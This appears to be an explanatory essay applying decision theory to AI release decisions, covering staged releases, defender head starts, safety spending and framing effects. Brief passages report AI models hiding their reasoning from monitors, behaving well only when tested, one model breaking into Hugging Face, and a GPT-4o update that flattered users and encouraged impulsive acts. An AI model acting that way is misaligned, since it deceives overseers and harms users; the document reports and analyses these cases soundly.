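|---|---|---|---|
| First case: restrict | Small harm | Small harm | Small harm |
| First case: release | Severe attack | No harm | Small harm |
| Second case: restrict | Small harm | Small harm | Severe attack |
| Second case: release | Severe attack | No harm | Severe attack |

A board that followed the common pattern would restrict the model in the first case, where it can rule out a severe attack, and release it in the second, where the chance of an attack is 66% or 67% and the difference seems slight. This combination violates independence, because in each case the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two cases are identical. However, people who choose this way in Allais's problem are choosing between prizes, and a board might not do the same with harms.

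The pattern also makes it hard to stick to a plan. Suppose the board waits to see whether events will settle the outcome whatever it decides, and they do not. Only tickets 1 to 34 remain, so in both cases the board must now choose between a certain small harm and a 1 in 34 chance (about 3%) of a severe attack. It had planned to restrict the model in the first case and release it in the second. To carry out both plans, it would have to make opposite choices between the same two options.

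Some theorists defend Allais's pattern by describing the outcomes more fully. An attack may be worse if the board could have ruled it out, because the directors will regret it more and the public will blame them more. The two cases then involve different outcomes, and independence no longer applies in the same way. But a board could excuse almost any inconsistency this way. Gustafsson would distinguish two outcomes only where it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He also constructs a money pump against the pattern.

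Lara Buchak leaves the outcomes as they are and changes the expected utility formula. In her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, how much a bad outcome counts can depend on what else might have happened and on how willing the decision-maker is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. A board could therefore show Allais's pattern and still follow a stable rule. Whether to call that board consistent depends on whether one accepts independence. The board should at least be able to state its attitude to risk before the next decision and apply the same attitude there.

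### When an added option is evidence

Adding an option can reasonably change a choice among the old ones. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may prefer to go home, because you have learned something about him from the offer.

A board might likewise prefer limited access to a hold, then switch to the hold after staff propose a second version of limited access, with an engineer on call day and night to cut customers off. The directors may have taken the proposal as evidence that staff expect trouble, in which case their values need not have changed. By contrast, if an executive adds publication of the model's weights to the list of options only to make full release look moderate, the directors learn nothing about the model.

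A change in wording can be evidence. If a safety team has always reported the share of dangerous requests that its filter stops, and one month instead reports the share that gets through, a director may reasonably suspect that the team is worried. Invariance applies only when both descriptions give the directors the same evidence about the outcomes.

What an option amounts to can also depend on the alternatives. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences are no longer circular if staying at home as a coward counts as a different outcome from simply staying at home. Directors may similarly feel that delaying a release looks timid when a rival has just launched. If they care about that, they should say so, because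 otherwise nobody can check whether they give it the same weight next time.

### Benefits and catastrophes on one scale

Completeness may be too strict a requirement for a board's preferences. A model might speed up vaccine research and also help someone start an epidemic. A director could reasonably think that neither releasing nor holding the model is better, without thinking that the two options are equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as an extra day of revenue, would settle the choice. When it doesn't, the director's preferences are incomplete.

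Incomplete preferences can also lead to waste. Suppose a board cannot rank limited access against a hold, even when the hold comes with a two-week delay. It could switch from the hold to limited access, then back to the hold with the delay, and lose two weeks without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson argues that a careful board would not make the first switch, but then constructs a longer series of offers that leaves even a careful board worse off. That argument needs more assumptions than the argument against circular preferences. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgements people make and does not require a judgement about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements. A board with incomplete preferences can meet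 that condition unless its existing preferences are circular.

The weaker condition seems more reasonable for release decisions, but it would allow a board with incomplete preferences to release one model and hold back another just like it. Outsiders could not tell whether a rival's launch had swayed the board. The board could avoid this problem by announcing in advance how it will choose between options it cannot rank, for example by taking whichever is easier to reverse.

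Some directors may want to go further and refuse any added chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. They would then reject continuity, which implies that a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome can be worth taking. People take such chances when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches have nevertheless defended a theory without continuity as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. In their theory, avoiding catastrophe comes first and other benefits only break ties. But holding a model back also carries some chance of catastrophe, because thieves could steal it. A board that gave absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would therefore have to choose the option with the lower chance of it, even if the difference were one in a billion, regardless of any other benefits.

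### What consistency leaves open

A board can meet every one of these requirements and still be reckless. Suppose the directors consider holding a model back exactly as good as a release with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of a severe attack. They would then always release a model with a 39% chance of leading to such an attack, however anyone described the choice. Their decisions would also be consistent but dangerous if they valued lives properly and always underestimated the risk. Decision theorists set aside whether a person's values and beliefs are reasonable, so showing that a developer's decisions are consistent doesn't show whether it releases models safely.

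Different decisions can be consistent. The board that valued a hold at 0.99 would release the safer of its two models and hold back the riskier one, using the same ranking both times. When a developer treats two models differently, or changes its mind about one, the question is which fact, piece of evidence or openly revised value accounts for the difference.

Any two models differ in some way, so a difference can justify treating them differently only if it meets three conditions. The directors must have known about it, or had evidence of it, when they decided. It must affect how likely the outcomes are or how good they are. The directors must also be willing to give it the same weight next time. If a rival has just released a model that gives attackers the same help, the marginal risk of a release is lower, which may account for a change from hold to release. If the rival's model lacks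 the dangerous ability, its launch may still threaten the developer's sales. A board that releases for that reason has put a value on market share, and it should say so and apply the same value when no rival has launched.

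## When does releasing in stages pay, and how much should be spent on safety?

An invented example shows when what a developer learns from a first stage is worth the delay.

Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a finished model. A full release would bring a benefit of 100, in whatever unit the board uses to compare outcomes. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause 3,000 in harm once everyone has access. A full release is therefore worth 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −50. A hold is worth 0, because the board measures the other options against it. If the board had only these two options, it should hold the model.

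The board could also release the model to a small group first. The delay causes a loss of 10. If the model has the flaw, this limited release also does 1% of the full harm, or 30, but the group finds the flaw 80% of the time, and the developer then withdraws the model. If the group finds nothing, the developer proceeds to full release.

| What happens | Probability | Value if it happens | Probability × value |
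|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no flaw | 95% | 100 − 10 = 90 | 85.5 |
| The group finds the flaw | 4% | −10 − 30 = −40 | −1.6 |
| The group misses the flaw | 1% | 100 − 10 − 30 − 3,000 = −2,940 | −29.4 |

The last column adds up to 54.5, so staging is much better than either a hold or an immediate full release.

Staging is the best option because the board learns something before it commits to a full release. If the group finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 1%, and a full release is then worth about 69. Decision theorists call the gain from learning before choosing the value of information. Here it is 66, which exceeds the 11.5 lost to staging (10 from delay and 1.5 from expected harm during the stage). Even a perfect test that caused no delay or harm would be worth only 95.

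The result depends on how often the group finds the flaw. If it never did, the board would get the −50 of a full release and lose another 11.5 on the stage, for a total of −61.5. Each percentage point of flaws caught adds 1.45, so if c is the share caught, staging is worth 145c − 61.5. This is better than a hold, which is worth 0, only when c is more than about 42%. Below about 34%, the board should not go on to full release even if the group finds nothing, so the stage would lose 11.5 without ever changing the decision.

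With the other numbers unchanged, staging is the best option when the chance of a flaw is between about 0.4% and 12.7%. Below that range, a full release isn't worth delaying, and above it, the model should be held back.

False alarms reduce the benefit. If the group wrongly condemned one sound model in ten, staging would be worth 45 instead of 54.5.

The decision also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers. A full release is then worth 85 to the developer and staging about 83, so the developer would skip the stage, even though a full release leaves society worse off than a hold.

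### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that the developer can end the harm by withdrawing the model. If the first stage published the weights, finding the flaw later would not reduce the harm, and the board would get the −50 of a full release, made worse by the delay. Even when withdrawal would prevent some of the harm, staging is no better than a hold if the first stage does more than about 37% of the full harm. This could happen if a few users pass on what they obtained from the model to many others.

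Some flaws appear only when very many people use a model. Suppose a flaw appears on average once in a million conversations, and the first group has 200,000 conversations. The chance that the flaw appears at all is only 18%, far below the 42% needed to justify staging. With 600,000 conversations the chance rises to 45%, which is just enough, provided somebody recognises the problem when it occurs. A larger group would catch more flaws, but it would also put more people at risk during the stage.

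Holding a model back also carries risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with staff debates over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some staff thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For this reason, the company has also staged access for its own staff. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 30 essay that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued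 testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Internal risk does not favour a release if staff would use the model in the same way whatever the board decided, because it then lowers the value of every option equally. But a hold can leave a flaw undiscovered that outside users would have found. If that flaw would do harm of 600 inside the company or through its systems, the hold is worth −30, and staging beats it if the group catches more than about 22% of flaws and the developer stops using a model it knows to be flawed. If the internal harm were more than 1,000, even a full release would beat the hold. The board could avoid much of this risk by switching the model off, although thieves could still steal the weights.

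The Axios report also casts doubt on high catch rates. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Testers may find most ordinary faults and still miss a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. A board that based its 80% estimate on experience with simpler models could be far too confident.

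### A head start for defenders

The developer in the example gains from staging by learning about its model. Staging can also help when the developer already knows exactly what a model can do, if people who defend computer systems can use the extra time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *The Oracle's Gambit* as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it. An AI lab moves first and chooses W, the number of rounds in which only defenders have its new model. If W is 0, defenders and attackers receive the model at the same time. The lab can instead impose an embargo, which leaves both groups with the previous model throughout the game.

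Defenders and attackers then race over each software flaw. A defender must find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users must install. An attacker must build an exploit, either after finding the flaw or by working backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it does 1 unit of damage per round if no users have installed the patch, and less as more of them do.

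The lab's payoff is

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

where u(W) is the defenders' welfare, which is the expected damage and the cost of their work, counted as a negative number. The cost to the lab of each round of delay is c. For an embargo, the number of rounds is the whole length of the game. The lab chooses the W with the highest payoff.

To put numbers into the game, Landolt and colleagues let each round stand for a week and the game last 48 rounds. Published figures put the average time to repair software flaws at about 63 days, so they assume that a shipped patch reaches another 11% of users each week. They set both the cost of delay and the cost of each defensive action at 0.05. For the probabilities, they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, among them a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and to estimate each rate from benchmark results and developers' documents. The averages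 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (both sides) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Build a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a success rate of 0.25 takes four rounds on average. By the same calculation, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 rounds to find one flaw and build an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost 12 rounds, and the defender usually finishes first because it has the stronger model.

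Giving everyone a better model does little for defenders in this game. When both sides move from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models compared, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. An embargo creates no gap between the two sides either, because both keep the older model.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two vulnerabilities, the best window is 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, it reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48. The lab loses 0.05 per round of delay, or 1.2 in total, so the net gain is 2.28. With one vulnerability, the best window is about 12 rounds. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

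The direction of this result is more credible than the number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated rates at random 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, and a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. But they based the amount of variation on disagreement among five roles played by one language model, GPT-5.1. An error in GPT-5.1's estimates of how well models build exploits would probably affect all five roles. The estimates also rest on benchmark scores, which measure performance on whole tasks and had to be converted into weekly odds for a single step.

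The cost of delay is also an assumption. The researchers had no public figure for it, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 because the best window at that value is neither zero nor the whole game. They found a head start worthwhile for Mythos Preview at every cost they tried, but its length shrinks as the cost rises. A board that adopted the study's figure of 24 weeks would also be adopting the researchers' assumption about how much delay costs its own company.

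The game assumes that attackers never obtain the new model before the window ends, which is probably its most favourable assumption for staging. If they stole it in the second week, defenders would lose most of the benefit while the delay continued to hurt the lab. The game also gives all defenders the model at once, whereas a real programme leaves out many software makers. It includes no models from other labs that attackers could use instead, so it cannot show how long a head start would last once a rival released something similar. It also leaves out harm that the model might do on its own.

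### Waiting as an option

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell later. A real option is the same kind of right applied to a practical decision, such as whether to build a factory. The right to wait is worth more when the future is uncertain and the decision is hard to reverse. In the worked example, the board pays 11.5 for the right to stop before the full 3,000 is at stake. The board would lose that right if it published the weights.

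*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies this idea to AI releases, which often follow a pattern of long quiet periods, small updates and an occasional major change. In the model, a firm watches a private measure of its technical state and reputation, which moves partly at random. The firm can make a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo. Its best policy is to patch when the measure falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it rises to an upper one, and wait in between.

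A firm that follows fixed triggers is consistent, because the same state always leads to the same move. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this because they see only the results the firm publishes. In Buhai's model, the firm does best to stop publishing for a short, announced period around a major decision. He predicts that firms will disclose less about performance and safety just before big releases and much more afterwards, which would leave the public least informed about an AI model shortly before its release.

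The two models differ in whose interests count. The firm in *Real Option AI* maximises its own value, so harm to strangers matters only if it affects that value. The lab in *The Oracle's Gambit* counts all of the defenders' losses as its own.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly society should adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might be harmful. In their model, industries decide when to adopt it. Society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster, and if one occurs, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot easily abandon it. Society does best by adopting it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows with the productivity gains, a technology that improves more quickly should spread more slowly, because more is at stake if it proves harmful. Firms that do not bear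 all the damage adopt too early, as the developer did in the worked example when it bore only a tenth of the harm.

This last model concerns whole industries over years, so a board cannot use it to decide how many weeks to wait. It does give a reason to doubt the common view that a fast-moving technology leaves no time for caution. On Landolt and colleagues' account, a bigger jump in capability also justifies a longer head start, but there the reason is that the attackers' older AI model is further behind.

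### The price of a percentage point

Releasing a model in stages is one way to lower the chance of disaster. A developer can also do more testing, improve monitoring or strengthen security, and a consistent board should put the same price on a given reduction in risk whichever measure achieves it.

Suppose a board pays $400 million to cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point on one model. A month later, it refuses to pay $50 million for the same cut on another model, where a disaster would be just as bad. These decisions are inconsistent, because the payment makes sense only if the cut is worth at least $400 million to the board, and the refusal only if it is worth no more than $50 million. In effect, the board treated the disaster as a loss of at least $40 billion in the first case and at most $5 billion in the second.

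If the board had refused the expensive measure and bought the cheap one, the total risk across the two models would have been the same and it would have saved $350 million. The waste is clear even without knowing the right price for a percentage point of risk. The comparison does not show whether the board should have spent more or less overall, because a board that puts a high price on a percentage point should have bought both measures, and one that puts a low price on it should have bought neither.

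To decide how much to spend on safety, a board has to set the most it will pay for each percentage point of risk reduction, then buy every measure that costs less, starting with the cheapest. It should judge each measure by how much it reduces the risk left after the other safeguards. In the worked example, cutting the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4% is worth 30 if the developer releases the model to everyone at once, but only 7.1 if a first stage catches 80% of flaws. A board could therefore pay different amounts for these two cuts without being inconsistent.

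Other differences can be legitimate too. The $400 million might pay for a monitoring system that protects the next five models, so the cost per model would be much lower. The directors might also doubt that the cheap measure would work because the estimate behind it is so weak. They would then have to write down the smaller reduction they expect, because otherwise they could excuse any refusal by saying they doubt the estimate.

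Gaps of this kind are common in health and safety spending. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, nearly 150 times the medical figure.

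These findings concern public health and safety, and they do not transfer directly to AI developers. Different agencies, hospitals and legislatures make these decisions under different laws, so no single decision-maker contradicted itself. People may also have reasons to pay more to prevent some deaths than others, for example when the victims did not choose the risk, but it is hard to believe that such reasons explain a 150-fold difference. A developer has less excuse for a gap like that, because the same few executives approve the spending on every model.

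### What developers say they have spent

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new monitoring software, which checks a model's internal activity at every token (the small pieces of text a model processes), adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and for Astra whenever it uses tools. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it had not been monitoring that model in this way. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment.

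Anthropic has mostly described its safety effort in terms of time and staff rather than money. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei announced the decision on November 30, attributed it to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident, and said the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

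Accounts of the six weeks differ. Johnson describes them as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, whereas Scripps News distinguishes the pause in general releases from the delayed start of pretraining. Amodei's words, as Johnson quotes them, support that distinction. He said Anthropic paused some launches because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models. The distinction affects the cost, because postponing a launch loses sales now, while postponing pretraining delays a product that customers would not have seen for months.

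Outsiders also cannot check how much time Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus. Its author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. According to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part, though far from all, of the lost time.

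The six-week delay costs Anthropic whatever it loses by having its next model later, which depends on how far its rivals advance in the meantime. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six weeks at that rate would come to about $3.8 billion in revenue or $2.1 billion in computing, but neither sum is the cost of waiting, because the company went on selling its existing models during the delay and could use its chips for other work.

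Anthropic's share price is no better as an estimate of the cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, as WPXI reports, but according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy them that day because they were joining a major index. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors saw no cost. Amodei has said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but he put no value on it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or commercial lead for its mission, and replies that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. Without amounts, nobody can tell how often Anthropic has done so or how much it gave up.

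OpenAI's 20% raises a similar problem. It is a share of the computing used for certain training runs and tasks, so converting it to dollars requires knowing what those runs cost. Some safety spending also serves other purposes. Better protection for model weights keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects a valuable product from competitors, so a company might pay for much of it even if its models were harmless.

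Calculating an implied price also requires knowing how much the spending reduced risk, and neither company has given a figure for these measures. OpenAI's promised estimates of the probability of severe harm could eventually provide one if it made an estimate before and after each measure. Until then, the uncertainty is too large to compare companies or models. For example, a delay that cost $1 billion would imply a price of $500 million per percentage point if it reduced the chance of disaster by two points, but $10 billion per point if it reduced that chance by a tenth of a point.

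## Does the way options are described change the choice?

Experiments since the 1970s have found that people often choose differently when only the description of their options changes, or when they have to name a price instead of picking an option. Most participants were students, but some were doctors, gamblers or professional traders. None was deciding whether to release an AI model, so these results can't show how strongly such changes would affect a developer's board.

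### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same as before. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording.

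Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. A square root can illustrate this effect. Saving 200 people then has a value of √200, or about 14, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of √600, or about 8, so the sure option looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −16, so the gamble looks better. The theory also holds that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size.

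A release paper, the document staff put before a board, can contain the same choice. Suppose 600 hospitals run software with a flaw that attackers will soon exploit. With limited access to a new model, a few expert teams would certainly fix the flaw at 200 of them in time. With full release, there is a one-third chance that all 600 are fixed in time and a two-thirds chance that none are. Staff could describe limited access as "200 hospitals protected" or as "400 hospitals left exposed". If directors reacted as the students did, most would choose limited access after reading the first description and full release after reading the second.

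A hold can likewise be described as six weeks of delay or as six weeks of added protection. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people accept a bad outcome more readily when they see it as the cost of getting something than as an uncompensated loss. A hold may therefore be easier to approve when it is described as "the cost of finishing the tests" than as "six weeks of lost sales".

It is harder to predict which way such wording would push a real board. In the disease problem, the gamble's bad outcome is likely. In a release paper, the choice is more often between a sure, moderate loss and a small chance of a severe one, and prospect theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Describing a hold as a loss could make a risky launch more tempting, but giving too much weight to a 1% chance of disaster would make it less tempting.

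Later work suggests that the original result was unusually large. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Anton Kühberger pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found a small to moderate effect overall that varied widely between research designs (*The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, 1998). An effect of that size would mostly matter when a board was already close to evenly split.

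### Certain protection against part of the danger

People also give too much weight to descriptions that sound certain. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common virus strains with identical symptoms, even though the reduction in risk was the same.

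The same AI safeguard can often be described as eliminating one risk or as reducing the overall risk. For example, if biological and cyber misuse of a model are equally likely and equally harmful, a filter that stops all of the biological misuse and none of the cyber misuse leaves the same total risk as one that stops half of each. Staff could write that the first filter "eliminated the biological risk", which may win it more support. There can be good reasons to prefer that filter, such as full protection being easier to verify, but staff would have to give those reasons.

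A staged plan can create the same false certainty. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Anyone who got through could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. Of the 85 participants, 74% chose the $30. Counting the first stage, they were choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the researchers offered another group that choice directly, only 42% chose the chance of $30. People in the staged version seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as a sure thing.

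Similarly, a board that approves a whole sequence of gates in advance may read that a monitoring system "guarantees" a benefit to defenders once the model reaches the public stage. If the model has only a one-in-four chance of reaching that stage, the benefit is no more certain than the $30 was.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates that used pairs of bets roughly like this one. The students first chose the bet they preferred in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the likelier, smaller win often put a higher price on the other bet.

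A student who prefers the first bet but prices the second higher has ranked the two bets in opposite orders, which is called a preference reversal. The two psychologists later found the same pattern among experienced gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

Lichtenstein and Slovic trace the reversal to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually by too little, so a large prize leaves the price too high. When people choose between two bets, they have no natural starting point, and the size of the prize influences them less.

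The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the finding away. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible causes that would have left economic theory intact, such as weak incentives, confusion about the task, and participants' suspicion of experiments run by psychologists. They designed experiments to remove these causes, but the reversals persisted, even when people played for real money. Collins and James (2015) note that the phenomenon persisted despite these changes in method, but that Cox and Grether made it less frequent in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals ran about equally in both directions, which looks more like random error than a bias towards long shots. A developer's board gets little practice of that kind, because it makes a few major release decisions a year and may never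 learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) found that reversals happen mainly because people overprice bets with a low probability and a high payoff. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, and people give more weight to information that is in the same unit as the answer they have to give. The paper also tested whether people's preferences run in a circle, like those of the board that lost six weeks by switching plans, and found that this could not explain most of the reversals.

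The same thing could happen when a board compares two versions of a model. Suppose one would almost certainly save hospitals a modest amount of work, and the other has a small chance of leading to a major drug. The directors may choose the reliable version if the chair asks which to release first, but value the other more highly if the finance department asks what each is worth, because the drug could earn billions. The ranking would then depend on which question they were asked, and a developer that used votes for some models and revenue forecasts for others could contradict itself without any director changing their mind.

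### One at a time or side by side

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, found another kind of reversal in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

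Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries together, they can judge the number of entries, which matters more than the cover.

Boards usually see models one at a time, months apart. Suppose outside experts spent 100 hours trying to break one model's safeguards and found nothing embarrassing. They spent 1,000 hours on another and found one strange but harmless response, which the developer then fixed. Few directors would know how many hours are enough, so the strange response would stand out and the second model might seem more worrying. If the directors read both reports together, they would notice that the experts had tested the second model for ten times as long.

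Comparing models side by side can also mislead. Success rates of 0.3% and 0.4% on a dangerous task may look very different, although the gap might be due to chance and neither rate might matter in practice. But comparison does show whether the board is using one standard for both models.

People can also end up worse off when they consider decisions separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Both choices seem reasonable, and 73% of people made both. Together, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined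 bets to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

The participants saw both decisions together, and the arithmetic was easy. A board that sets the monitoring budget in March and approves a release in June is much less likely to notice that the two decisions combine badly. The board that bought an expensive safety measure and then refused a cheaper one with the same effect would have seen the problem at once if it had considered both proposals together.

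### Safety first in words, cheap in the budget

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic studied a conflict between money and lives in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They told people that about 600 people died each year in road accidents in Israel and described two programmes:

| | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

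Two-thirds of the participants asked to choose picked Programme X, which saves 70 more lives than the other programme and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per additional life. Other participants saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $30 million for X, for example, would prefer the other programme when X costs $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X at the original prices.

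The researchers concluded that the more important feature has more influence when people choose between options than when they set a price. When people choose, they look for a reason they can defend, and "lives matter more than money" is a good one. To fill in a missing cost, they have to work out how much money balances 70 lives, and that principle doesn't give them an amount.

This may explain why a developer that sincerely ranks safety first then spends little on it. Its directors might all choose a safer model over an earlier launch. But if asked how many weeks of delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, they might accept so few that almost every launch would go ahead on time. They could hold both views honestly without ever noticing the conflict, though an outsider might call it hypocrisy.

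The experiment doesn't establish which answer is right. Choosing between the options may lead people to overvalue lives because it lets them ignore the cost, or setting a price may lead them to undervalue lives because it draws their attention to money. A board could legitimately settle on either value, as long as it used the same one for its budgets and its release decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

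Benefits are often easier to measure than harms. A release paper might report that users prefer the new model in 58% of comparisons, while a tester can say only that something about it seems wrong. Hsee's explanation suggests that directors would give the percentage more weight because they know how to read it. The finding on prices suggests the same if the board expects the final case for release to be in numbers.

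OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025 fits this pattern. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process.

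OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, saw by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving, and began a full rollback the next day. The company now says that launching was the wrong call and that the testers had picked up on a problem its other measures missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was following its metrics over these hands-on checks.

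The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also counted those ratings, so training had pushed the model towards what the tests measured. Because people like flattery, the model's tendency to flatter could have raised its score even though it was a flaw.

The update also resembles the experiment in which people made two choices that were sensible separately but bad together. OpenAI had combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

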